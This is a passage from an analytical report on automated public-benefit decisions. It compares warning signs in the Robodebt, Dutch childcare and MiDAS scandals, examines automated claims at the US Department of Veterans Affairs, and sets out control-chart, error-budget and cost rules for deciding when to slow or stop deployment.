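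Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim benefits. Officials had used averages before, but usually after trying to get payslips from employers. Robodebt left that task to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier.

| Event | Date | Distance from the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | December 2014 | 59 months before |
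| Scheme begins, with staff still handling cases | July 2015 | 52 months before |
| Online system reaches full rollout | September 2016 | 38 months before |
| Complaints and press reports multiply | December 2016 | 35 months before |
| A tribunal member rules against averaging | March 2017 | 32 months before |
| An outside law firm's draft advice calls averaging unlawful | August 2018 | 15 months before |
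| Government stops raising debts from averaging alone | November 2019 | Halt |
| Government promises refunds | May 2020 | 6 months after |

The first warning about the Robodebt scheme came in December 2014, before it had raised any debts. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the proposal put to cabinet left out the legal problem.

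The first measurable warning sign was a jump in volume. The Department of Human Services had been examining around 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 it was sending about that many letters a week. It could not plausibly have added enough staff to check 50 times as many cases to the old standard.

Callers to Centrelink, the department's payments service, got about 55 million busy signals in the year to June 2017, up from about 29 million the year before. These figures cover every kind of benefit and count each redial, so they can't show how much Robodebt contributed. But they do show that callers often couldn't get through on the phone, which was the usual way to report an error.

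Complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to open an investigation in January 2017. Its April report criticized the department's planning and noted that the department's early letters had omitted the scheme's helpline number. That omission would have reduced the number of calls about mistakes. The Ombudsman did not rule on whether averaging was lawful, and the Royal Commission later found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman's office.

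Tribunal rulings came later than complaints because people first had to ask the department to review its own decision. In March 2017, about six months after the full rollout, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. More such rulings followed, and a minister later put the total at 424.

The department accepted these adverse rulings in the individual cases and did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were normally public and a loss would have been hard to ignore. Rulings at the lower level were private, so a claimant's lawyer could not easily find out that another claimant had already won on the same point. There was also fewer than one adverse ruling for every 1,000 of the roughly 470,000 debts the government eventually promised to refund.

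A manager who tracked only the number of cases lost might have missed the problem, but reading one of the rulings would have revealed it, because the reasoning applied to every debt that relied on averaging.

Legal action ended the scheme. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, challenged her debt in court with help from a legal aid service. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not support a debt. The government changed the scheme in November and conceded Amato's case the same month. It agreed to settle a class action a year later, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

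### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is often described as an algorithm scandal, but three separate things harmed the families.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases which applications were likely to contain errors. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had unlawfully used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported a year later that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, which made it difficult for them to disagree with the score.

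The tax authority and the courts read the law to mean that parents lost the entire benefit if they could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. If a family received €10,000 towards care costing €12,000, and could prove it had paid €1,500 of its €2,000 share, officials would demand all €10,000, although only €500 was in doubt. Because the law determined the amount, a perfectly accurate model would still have led to such demands.

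Officials also treated whole groups as suspects. In 2014 a fraud team investigated a childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of a few hundred parents who used it, without establishing whether each had done anything wrong. Investigators chose these parents because of the agency they used, so even a careful test of the risk-scoring model would not have revealed how they were treated.

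| Event | Date | Distance from the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring model comes into use | 2013 | About 6 years before |
| Parents in the Eindhoven case begin to object | 2014 | About 5 years before |
| An internal lawyer recommends compensation | March 2017 | 31 months before |
| National Ombudsman criticizes the benefits office | August 2017 | 26 months before |
| National press begins to investigate | September 2018 | 13 months before |
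| Highest administrative court rejects the all-or-nothing rule | October 2019 | Halt |
| Government promises €30,000 to each affected parent | December 2020 | 14 months after |

The halt date is less clear here than in the other two cases because the model, the all-or-nothing legal rule and the group investigations ended at different times. October 2019, when the all-or-nothing rule ended, is the best choice because that rule caused most of the financial damage.

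The earliest usable signal was slow handling of objections. Parents in the Eindhoven case waited for an answer far longer than the law allowed, while their benefits remained stopped. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the Dutch government, examined the cases of 232 of these families in a 2017 report and concluded that the office had treated them unfairly. The office could easily have measured the delay at any time by listing the objections past their deadline.

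Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the benefits office, gave an even clearer warning in March 2017, when she wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in late 2020. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry called the families' treatment an unprecedented injustice.

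Court rulings were a misleading indicator for most of this time. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held for years that the law required full repayment. The tax authority could take each victory as confirmation that it was right, and a low reversal rate would have looked reassuring to anyone monitoring it. The court changed its position in October 2019. In 2021, both it and the lower courts published reviews of their own rulings and acknowledged that they had given parents too little protection.

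Compensating the parents required far more staff than anyone had planned for. An early official estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but more than 60,000 applied for compensation. For each application, staff had to review old files, some of them incomplete, so families who had already waited years for an answer to their objections waited years more for redress.

### Comparing the three cases

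| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Fraud cases tripled in a year | Roughly 50 times as many cases | Little use, because the harm lay in the size of each demand |
| Appeals and objections | Large backlog, and judges upheld 8% of fraud findings | 424 adverse rulings, few compared with the debts | Long delays, but the agency kept winning in court |
| Staff warnings | Yes, but the earliest has no firm date | Yes, before launch | Yes, in writing |
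| Misleading signal | Rising penalty income | Few formal losses, none of them public | Favourable court rulings |
| Human review | Present in some cases, under the same rules | Mostly removed | Present, but officials did not see the reasons for a score |
| What leaders had | Regular project updates and evidence from hearings. The director denied knowing of serious problems | Legal advice and adverse rulings | A legal memo and the Ombudsman's report |

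All three agencies seem to have had some information about the problems. In Australia and the Netherlands, senior people received written advice that the practice was wrong but continued it for more than two years, so better measurements alone would probably not have stopped either scheme. Michigan is less clear, because the director may not have seen the hearing results, and she did act once staff told her about the number of fraud findings.

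No single metric gave warning in all three cases. The reversal rate was alarming in Michigan but reassuring in the Netherlands, because Dutch courts applied the same harsh rule as the agency. Volume was a strong signal in both averaging schemes but would not have revealed the Dutch problem. In all three cases, a knowledgeable person inside the organization objected in specific terms. These objections are the hardest signal to chart, but an organization can count how many it receives and how many get a written answer.

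The lead times are a poor way to rank the indicators because each depends on both how early the signal came and how long leaders ignored it. Carney's first ruling has a lead time of 32 months, compared with four for Michigan's backlog peak. If the Australian government had stopped the scheme in May 2017, the ruling's lead time would have been two months.

The time from rollout to signal is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how the organization responded. Carney's ruling came about six months after Robodebt's full rollout. Michigan's annual total was complete 14 months after MiDAS started, though monthly figures would have been available sooner. Legal doubts about Robodebt came before launch, as did Michigan's staff cuts. By this measure, legal advice and a comparison of planned volume with staffing give the earliest warning, followed by complaints and then tribunal rulings.

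### What known failures cannot show

This section covers these three cases because they went badly wrong. Nobody has assembled a comparable set of automated systems that worked reasonably well, so we can't tell how often the same warning signs appear without a scandal.

Suppose 100 agencies automate their decisions and three of them cause a scandal, all after their appeal backlogs started growing. If 27 of the other 97 agencies also have a growing backlog, then treating a growing backlog as a warning sign produces 30 alarms, 27 of them false. If only one of the 97 does, one alarm in four is false. The three scandals are the same in both cases, so estimating the false alarm rate also requires backlog data from agencies that had no scandal.

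Fraud cases in Michigan rose from 4,318 in 2010 to 9,371 in 2011, two years before MiDAS. An alert set to go off when cases doubled would have gone off then, but it may have been a false alarm. The recession or an interim fraud-detection product that the state bought in 2011 may explain the rise. However, the agency's case reviews covered only findings from October 2013 onwards, so many of the 2011 findings may also have been wrong, in which case the alarm would have been justified.

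Internal warnings raise the same difficulty. Investigators who search a failed agency's files will find a memo that predicted the failure, partly because large organizations produce many memos that raise concerns. Michigan Public's *Report reveals problems with state unemployment insurance software before fraud scandal* (2017) describes emails from the early days of MiDAS that showed concern, but most big software projects probably generate similar emails in their first months. Palmen's memo is more convincing because it named particular families, described what the office had done wrong and recommended a remedy.

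The sample also leaves out undiscovered failures. Persistent lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed these three, and each scandal harmed enough people for victims to find one another. A system that wrongly refuses a few hundred people a year, with no shared lawyer or childcare agency to connect them, may never be exposed. Its warning signs could be different and much harder to notice.

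A better study is possible for unemployment insurance. American states report fraud cases to the US Department of Labor, the source of Bridge Magazine's figures for Michigan, and several states replaced their software in the same period. A researcher could identify every state where fraud cases more than doubled in a year, then have experts re-examine a random sample of fraud findings from those states and from states where the numbers stayed level. If the error rates were similar in both groups, a jump in fraud cases would be a poor warning sign, despite the Michigan example.

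## Automated benefit claims at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is harder to assess than those three scandals, whose warning signs are easy to see in hindsight, because its automation is still expanding and its indicators conflict. The VA paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026).

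### One tool gathers evidence and another system decides

Most of the public argument concerns Automated Decision Support, which uses machine learning. When a veteran claims compensation for a condition linked to military service, the tool searches the veteran's file and federal records and compiles a summary sheet. A claims processor then decides the claim. Paul Shute, a former VA official, told The War Horse that collecting and digesting evidence took about 86% of the time a claim was pending. The tool now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes.

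The processor is supposed to find any medical record the tool misses. *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), by the VA Office of Inspector General, notes that the summary sheet does not relieve staff of their duty to search the evidence. That safeguard worked poorly at first. An early version of the tool contributed to inaccurate ratings in 27% of a sample of 60 high blood pressure claims, according to Kime in *VA’s Automated Benefits System Made Errors*. VA has since changed the tool, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

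A separate system handles claims from the families of veterans who died of a service-related condition. It reads the death certificate and the application and applies fixed rules. If the claim satisfies them all, the software can grant a monthly payment and write the letter without human involvement. It sends every other claim to staff, so only staff can refuse a claim.

This difference makes official assurances easy to misunderstand. A VA official told lawmakers in July 2026 that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", U.S. Medicine reported. The statement does not cover survivors' payments, which are a different benefit, but a listener could have concluded that VA software never decides anything.

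### Faster decisions, more reviews

Average processing time fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days in spring 2026, according to testimony in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). The backlog, which VA defines as claims pending for more than 125 days, fell from a peak of about 400,000 in January 2024 to below 76,000 in 2026. VA also reported accuracy of just over 94%, its best in two years.

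The number of pending higher-level reviews, in which a more senior official decides a claim again on the same evidence, doubled between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026).

The 94% is the share of individual issues, such as one medical condition, that staff decided correctly. Only 83.31% of whole claims were free of errors. The two figures are compatible because a claim with three issues, each with an independent 94% chance of being decided correctly, has an 83% chance of being free of errors. A VA official defended the issue-based score because it shows where the problems are, whereas under the claim-based score a single mistake makes the whole claim count as wrong. That is reasonable, but a veteran receives a decision on the whole claim. At 3 million claims a year, 83.31% accuracy would leave about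 500,000 with at least one error, though not every error changes a payment.

A VA spokesman told The War Horse that accuracy per issue had dropped to 90% before it recovered. A rise from 90% to 94% cuts the share of issues with errors by 40%, so even with about a fifth more claims, the number of issues with errors should have fallen by more than a quarter. If the accuracy score is right, an increase in mistakes cannot easily explain the extra reviews.

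### Reviews per decision

A record number of decided claims would lead to more reviews even if decisions were no worse. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) gives yearly review totals from VA data. For claims decided, the table uses the 2024 total from The Washington Times (2025) and the rounded 2025 total from MeriTalk.

| Fiscal year | Claims decided | Higher-level reviews | Reviews per 100 claims | Successful reviews per 100 claims |
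|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,517,519 | 217,781 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | About 3 million | 283,975 | 9.5 | 2.3 |

Reviews rose by about 66,000. If the ratio of reviews to output had stayed at its 2024 level, higher output would have added about 42,000 reviews, or 63% of the increase. Higher output doesn't explain the other 24,000. The rise in successful reviews is more worrying, although Hennings attributes the higher success rate to senior officials becoming more willing to disagree with the first decision.

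These ratios are approximate. The review totals appear to count only finished reviews and leave out the growing queue, so 9.5 is probably too low. Veterans also have a year to request a review, so many reviews in 2025 concerned decisions from 2024. Grouping reviews by the date of the original decision would correct for this.

Margarita Devlin, the senior official in charge of benefits, told Congress that the appeal rate had held steady at around 11%. That rate may include appeals to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which the table omits. Even a steady 11% would have meant about 53,000 more appeals in 2025 than in 2024.

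The doubled queue does not by itself mean that veterans wait longer. VA finished 97.8% of higher-level reviews within its 125-day target in fiscal year 2025, up from 72.3% the year before. But the number of finished reviews rose by only 30%, and the queue would have grown by about as much if waits had stayed the same. The doubling therefore suggests that requests accelerated in 2026 or that reviews slowed down. Growth in first decisions probably explains only part of any acceleration, because VA processed its two-millionth claim of the fiscal year on 1 June 2026, less than a month earlier than in the previous fiscal year, according to American Legion's *VA processes 2 million disability benefits claims in record time* (2026).

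Some of the backlog may have moved from first decisions to reviews. Elizabeth Curda of the GAO told The War Horse that appeals have historically tended to rise as the claims backlog falls, because faster processing makes denials and mistakes more likely.

VA's way of measuring delay can hide this movement. VA OIG's *VA Developed Reporting Metrics for Appeals Modernization Act Decision Reviews* explains that if a higher-level review finds that VA failed to gather evidence it should have, the case becomes a new supplemental claim. The review and the new claim each have a 125-day target. A veteran could wait 81 days for the first decision, 120 for the review and 120 for the correction, a total of 321 days, and VA would have met its target at every step.

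Corrections may also inflate the number of claims decided. Supplemental claims rose by about 147,000 in fiscal year 2025. If VA counts them in its total of claims decided, that increase accounts for about 30% of the total's growth that year.

### What the inspector general found in survivors' claims

The best evidence about automated decisions comes from VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). It covered automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024, an estimated 8,119 of which were within its scope. Early testing had suggested that mistakes were more common when the cause of death involved high blood pressure, so the reviewers sampled 80 of those cases and 80 others. They weighted the results so that each high blood pressure case represented about 12 decisions and each of the others about 90.

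| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimated total among 8,119 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacked the required long explanation | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omitted findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary listed details in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

The reviewers mostly reported cautious lower limits, such as "at least 8,000" decisions or letters with a legal or procedural deficiency and "at least 2 percent" with a wrong payment. The central estimate for wrong payments is 418, or about 5%. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 124 to 713, because the sample included only nine such cases. For improper payments, the reported minimum is $2.7 million and the central estimate is $6.7 million.

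The two error rates differ so much because they measure different things. The software normally listed only the death certificate as evidence, even when it had also relied on proof that the claimant was the surviving spouse. It followed the same rules each time, so nearly every decision had the same defect. In most cases the available evidence supported the grant, and a wrong payment required unusual facts, such as a cause of death unrelated to military service or an incorrect start date.

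The deficiencies also vary in importance. Listing details in the wrong order on an internal document probably harms nobody, and staff, like the automated system, often skipped the long explanation. Omitting favourable findings matters more because those findings bind later officials. If a letter does not state that VA has accepted the death as service-related, a survivor who later disputes the start date may not know that this point is settled.

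The sample contained only granted claims, so it cannot show how often the software sent a valid claim to staff unnecessarily. Appeals would also have been a poor warning sign, since people who are overpaid have little reason to appeal. People who are underpaid have a reason, but an incomplete list of evidence in their letter makes the mistake harder to spot.

VA could have fixed the evidence list in April 2020, when an analyst reported through the department's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The office responsible closed the report that month without changing anything, reasoning that the decision and the letter together met the legal requirement. The inspector general checked 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. Measuring how quickly defect reports were closed would not have revealed this problem.

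### A weaker checklist for automated decisions

VA used separate quality checklists for automated and manual survivors' claims. The checklist for manual claims covered whether staff had gathered the right evidence, summarized it completely and reached an appropriate decision. The checklist for automated claims focused on whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. It did not fully cover the evidence list, and it omitted favourable findings and the written explanation.

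Reviewing automated decisions against a shorter checklist can make software look more accurate than staff. Suppose reviewers check 100 automated and 100 manual decisions, and five in each group pay the wrong amount. All 100 automated decisions also have an incomplete evidence list, as do ten of the manual decisions that paid the right amount. If reviewers check only the payment for automated decisions but check both the payment and the evidence list for manual ones, the software scores 95% and the staff score 85%, even though the software would score 0% if reviewers checked both for its decisions too.

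A zero would also be misleading, because it would reflect one faulty template without showing that 95 payments were correct. The comparison would be fairer if payments and notices were scored separately, with the same questions for both groups.

VA objected that manual checklists are designed to catch variation between people, which does not exist in rule-based software. This is a good reason to check fewer copies of the same letter, but someone still has to check the template against the law. In this case, carefully reviewing a single decision would have exposed the problem.

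The 94% accuracy score for disability claims is based on monthly checks by specialists, who review three to five randomly selected claims from each claims processor. A survivor's grant with no human processor presumably never enters that sample, so the weak checklist is not evidence that the score is inflated. The score could still miss errors if a specialist relies on the same summary sheet as the processor, because both may overlook the same missing record.

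### VA's objections and later changes

VA maintained that its automated decisions on survivors' claims met all legal requirements. It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and allows them to appear in either the decision or the letter. But the letters typically referred survivors to a generic list of legal criteria instead of stating what VA had found in their case. In May 2025, the VA staff responsible had also agreed with the reviewers that findings were missing.

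The department also asked how the reviewers had concluded that high blood pressure claims were more prone to error. The inspector general replied that the report drew no such conclusion. The published totals support this reply. The estimate of 418 wrong payments is consistent with the samples only if five of the nine wrong payments found came from the high blood pressure sample and four from the other. Those are error rates of 6% and 5% in samples of 80, which is not a meaningful difference.

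There was also a dispute over the PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances and required VA to send Congress a plan for modernizing its computer systems. Under the Act, automation "should not be end-to-end", but the plan did not mention that VA was granting some survivors' claims without human involvement. VA's lawyers had advised that the word "should" made this a principle rather than a strict requirement. Even if they were right, the omission left Congress with less information to judge the system.

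VA removed the long-explanation requirement from its manual in March 2025, which eliminated one type of deficiency without changing the software. It also agreed to revise the automated checklist and planned to correct the letters after moving to a new platform, with a target date of 31 October 2026. On 8 July 2026, the inspector general closed the recommendations on the checklist and the plan for Congress, but the recommendation to fix the automated decisions and letters remained open, according to the web page for VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*.

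### Warnings from employees, reporters and the GAO

In July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said some VA employees had reported that tools were producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). That November, a press investigation, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), reported employees' accounts of an automated tool whose mistakes can lead to delayed or denied benefits.

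These employees can compare the summary with the file, so their accounts are good evidence that the tool makes mistakes. The accounts are weaker evidence of how often it does, since people tend to remember the cases they had to repair. Jason Anderson, a former claims processor, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss" but did help him process more claims.

It can also be hard to tell whether software caused a particular error. Katz describes a veteran, Paul Rushing, whose denial letter discussed unrelated medical problems and cited an opinion his doctor had never given. Rushing suspected someone had copied text from another veteran's letter. A person or a program could have done that, and only a record of who or what wrote each passage would show which.

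Thomas, the GAO's chief scientist, warned Congress that the opacity of generative AI could make errors harder to detect and appeals more complicated. VA had implemented 28 of the GAO's 43 recommendations on disability compensation since 2021, and Thomas reported progress on the other 15. The warning about opacity applies less to the survivors' system, because VA staff wrote its rules. But that system's faulty evidence lists persisted for more than five years, so readable rules are not enough if nobody acts on defect reports.

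### Other possible causes

VA staff also make serious mistakes when no software is involved. In August 2026, VA OIG (2026) reported that VA had closed cases before making required benefit reductions, which was still costing at least $964,000 a month. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an employee whose job was to make the final check before payment. According to Task & Purpose, the employee approved benefits at 20 times the normal rate. A daily count of approvals per employee would have revealed the problem.

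Human corrections of software can be unreliable too. A May 2026 review (VA OIG, 2026) examined how staff overrode VA's rule-based rating software. Of an estimated 26,600 overrides in two categories, about 9,900 (37%) were unwarranted or poorly justified, including about 5,200 that staff should not have made. VA had not been reviewing overrides regularly. The direct cost was only about $67,200, so the finding was more a warning about human checks on the software than a sign of large financial loss.

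A new law and inexperienced staff may explain much of the earlier fall in accuracy. In spring 2022, before the PACT Act, accuracy was consistently close to 97%. The Act then brought a surge of claims and more complicated rules about when payments should start. VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and many of them needed time to learn the work.

In 2025, hiring stopped and VA raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. Steve Cohen (2026), a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, cited a VA dashboard showing no new hires at the benefits agency in fiscal year 2026. Tired staff may miss errors in a summary sheet that they would otherwise have caught, so overtime and automation could together be causing mistakes. Outsiders cannot calculate utilization without figures for how long a careful review takes and how many hours staff have available.

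The Board of Veterans' Appeals also raised its production target for top lawyers from three draft decisions a week to four. The higher target could affect the quality of appeal decisions, but not the first decisions that veterans are challenging.

The push for speed in 2025 does not clearly explain the rise in higher-level reviews either, since they grew by 54% in fiscal year 2024 and by 30% the year after. Chatbots may also make it easier for veterans to challenge decisions by helping with the paperwork. One 80-year-old veteran used ChatGPT to write a supplemental claim and gained $2,000 a month.

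Automation may also deserve less credit for the speed. Representative Mark Takano argued that VA had predicted in 2022 that the backlog would rise and then fall. Gallucci of the Veterans of Foreign Wars says in *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes* that VA expected a peak of about 600,000 claims in March 2024. The actual peak was lower and came earlier. Gallucci credits hiring and overtime as well as technology.

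### Data that would settle the question

Cohen asked VA in March 2026 how many claims each AI tool had handled per year, how many contained errors, whether staff caught those errors before the decision, and how many led to a review or appeal. The answers would be a good start, but simply comparing claims handled with and without a tool would be unfair. A presentation from SOCOM, the US Special Operations Command, shows that Automated Decision Support excludes certain claims, including those for conditions VA had previously denied. The tool may therefore receive easier cases and could look accurate even if it made staff less careful.

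A better comparison would be between claims for medical conditions VA has added to the tool and claims for conditions it has not yet added. Suppose the error rate for knee claims rises by 2 percentage points after the tool begins to handle them, while the rate for hearing claims, which it does not yet handle, rises by half a point over the same months. Overtime and new staff would probably affect both groups, so the tool's effect would be about 1.5 points. This works only if the two error rates were following similar trends beforehand.

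A randomized trial would be more convincing. VA could withhold the summary sheet from a small random share of eligible claims, then run a blind second review of those claims and an equal number decided with the sheet. It would need about 2,550 issues in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 8% in the share of issues decided wrongly. Reviewing them would take a lot of work but involve only a tiny share of VA's claims. The department plans to extend the tool to more conditions, and it could run the trial on each new set of conditions before making the tool standard for them.

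## Setting thresholds for slowing or stopping deployment

VA could run such a trial, learn that the share of wrong decisions had risen from 6% to 7%, and still not know what to do. Some managers would find the increase alarming, and others would accept it in exchange for faster payments. They will have less to argue about if they decide beforehand how bad a result must be for someone to act.

### Writing the rule before expansion

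The agency should set a baseline by measuring its catch rate, review times and utilization for several months before volume grows. Figures from after the expansion already reflect the extra pressure, so they make a poor baseline. HMRC had a useful baseline from its pilot. A rule against starting the rollout without the pilot's payroll check would have delayed it until experienced staff were available.

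The rule also needs to set a limit, name the person who acts when it is reached, and state what they do and when expansion can resume. For example, if reviewers catch 31 or fewer of the 50 errors planted in a month, the head of operations stops adding new types of case by the end of the next working day. Expansion resumes after reviewers catch at least 38 in each of two consecutive months. Besanson proposes similar rules for AI agents, with each limit accompanied by its legal or business source, the exact test, the point at which software checks it and the response.

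Leaders in Australia and the Netherlands carried on despite written warnings, so it matters who has the authority to stop a deployment. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of decisions is a bad choice. Ghanem argues that people should keep the last-resort power to halt an automated system, because a fault or an attacker may have compromised every check inside it. Software can still be able to stop itself, if only a person can restart it.

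When an indicator crosses its threshold, the agency can cap daily volume, freeze expansion, send certain cases to staff or switch the system off. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, slowing the agent down after it exceeded a softer limit reduced later overruns by 89.5% compared with a version without this response. The simulation doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real office, but it is a reason to plan responses milder than a shutdown as well.

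### Control charts

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart in the 1920s to help telephone equipment makers tell ordinary variation from a real change in quality. The user plots a measurement over time and marks limits that chance alone would rarely cross.

Suppose the agency plants 50 errors every month, and in the year before expansion its reviewers caught an average of 40. Even if they stay exactly as careful, the count will vary from month to month, with a standard deviation of

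√(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.83

Control charts usually set limits three standard deviations from the average, which here gives 31.5 and 48.5. If reviewers catch only 30 errors in a month, the result is below the lower limit. With a true catch rate of 80%, they would catch 30 or fewer in about one month out of 1,100, so chance is a poor explanation.

The conclusion is weaker if the 40 came from a single month's test, because luck could have raised that result as well as lowered the later one. The agency then has to compare two uncertain figures, 80% and 60%, whose average is 70%:

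z = (0.80 − 0.60) / √(0.70 × 0.30 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 2.18

A gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear by chance about 3% of the time, or 5% with a more cautious version of the test. That justifies a closer look, but it is much weaker evidence than a one-in-1,100 chance would be. A year of baseline data makes the same fall much easier to interpret.

Wide limits keep false alarms rare. A single office would cross the lower limit by chance about once every 33 years, but an agency with 20 offices should expect a false alarm at one of them about every 20 months.

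The disadvantage is that a moderate decline can go unnoticed for months. If the catch rate drops to 70%, each monthly test has a 14% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes seven months on average. At 10,000 decisions a month with 4% wrong, reviewers would miss about 280 extra errors in that time. The agency can add a rule that two results of 34 or fewer within three months also count as an alarm. This cuts the average wait to a little over four months, and one office would still have a false alarm only about once in 21 years.

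A control chart detects change, so it can't show that a system was wrong from the start. Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations followed the same rule every month after the law changed, so a chart that began then would have looked steady. The agency also needs an absolute limit, such as the largest share of wrong decisions it will accept.

### Error budgets

Software companies can use an error budget to decide when to stop releasing new features. The budget, an idea Google's engineers popularized, is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. For example, a website with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers may release new features while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they work on reliability and release only repairs.

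Suppose the benefits agency decides that no more than 1% of its final decisions may be wrong. With 10,000 decisions a month, its limit is 300 uncorrected errors a quarter. If 4% of decisions are wrong before review and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, they miss 80 a month, or 240 a quarter, which is 60 below the limit.

If the catch rate then falls to 60%, reviewers will miss 160 errors a month and the budget will run out before the end of the second month. The agency may not notice, because a family that wrongly loses a benefit may never complain, whereas a company knows when its website is down. If appeals and complaints reveal one missed error in ten, the agency will count 48 over the quarter and believe it has 252 left, when it has exceeded the budget by 180.

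An error budget for decisions therefore needs an estimate of undetected errors. If the agency plants 150 errors over the quarter and reviewers catch 90, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of about 8 percentage points. The software makes about 1,200 wrong outputs in a quarter, so reviewers probably missed between 390 and 570 of them, which exceeds the budget even at the low end.

Freezing new releases doesn't correct the errors the existing system makes. At a 60% catch rate, the agency would continue to miss 160 errors a month until it added reviewers or cut volume, so it also needs a higher limit that triggers one of those steps. Serious errors need a separate budget, because under a shared one, a month with few spelling mistakes could leave room for several wrongful fraud accusations.

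### Combining signals

Rising volume with flat staffing, falling review times and a falling catch rate can each have an innocent explanation, but overload becomes much more likely when all three happen together.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 monthly records from its offices, 50 of them from months when the office was overloaded. Each signal appears in 80% of overloaded months and 10% of healthy ones, independently of the others. The table compares four rules.

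| Rule for raising an alarm | Overloaded months detected (of 50) | False alarms (in 950 healthy months) | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen signal | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Any of the three | 50 | 257 | 16% |
| At least two of the three | 45 | 27 | 63% |
| All three | 26 | 1 | 96% |

Requiring at least two of the three signals detects more overloaded months than relying on a single signal, with fewer than a third as many false alarms. Requiring all three misses nearly half of the overloaded months, which is too many for an early warning.

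These results depend on the signals being independent, which they rarely are. Ghanem uses a formula for two checks that fail together, and the same algebra applies to two alarms:

chance that both occur = (chance of A × chance of B) + covariance

Covariance measures how much A and B tend to occur together. For instance, a seasonal rush of simple claims both raises volume and shortens reviews. If the covariance is 0.04, the two signals will coincide in 5% of healthy months instead of 1%, and that pair alone will cause about 48 false alarms instead of 10. Adding the catch rate helps because it comes from a separate test, so a busy season or a faulty clock in the case software is less likely to set it off.

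Some events should trigger action on their own. If a tribunal finds that the software applies an unlawful rule, the agency has no reason to wait for its review times to fall before acting.

### The cost of stopping too soon or too late

A false alarm delays decisions for no benefit, while a missed one lets wrong decisions continue. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary pause, M the harm that a justified pause would have prevented, and P the probability that the alarm is true. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

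P > F / (F + M)

If an unnecessary pause costs £50,000 and a missed overload costs £450,000, the agency should pause whenever the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being true. Even the weakest rule in the table meets that threshold. If the two costs are equal, the threshold rises to 50%, and only the rules that require two or three signals meet it. The agency can therefore set a more sensitive trigger for a pause that is cheap and reversible.

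Whether a pause reduces errors depends on what replaces the software. Suppose reviewers now miss 160 errors in 10,000 automated decisions a month, twice as many as before, but staff working without the software would get 300 wrong. Switching it off for a month would add 140 errors, even though the process has deteriorated. The agency can only make this comparison if it has measured the human error rate with the same checklist.

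Slowing deployment also hurts the people who have to wait longer. If VA returned to its old pace on disability claims, the average veteran would wait two more months for a decision, and some of those veterans need the money for rent.

Average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to slow or stop a system. Software errors may repeatedly affect the same group, and a wrongful fraud finding does more damage than a late payment. It often makes sense to stop only the harmful part of the system. An agency that doubts its software could let it grant claims but not refuse them, as VA does with survivors' claims, and most claimants would still get quick decisions.

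### What process safety learned after Texas City

In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting it, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that BP had relied too heavily on its low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. A site can reduce falls and cut hands while its alarms and pipes deteriorate, because those injuries have different causes from explosions. The liquid had also risen abnormally high in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, and BP had not investigated them as near misses.

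A benefits agency makes the same mistake if it treats short telephone queues as evidence that its decisions are correct.

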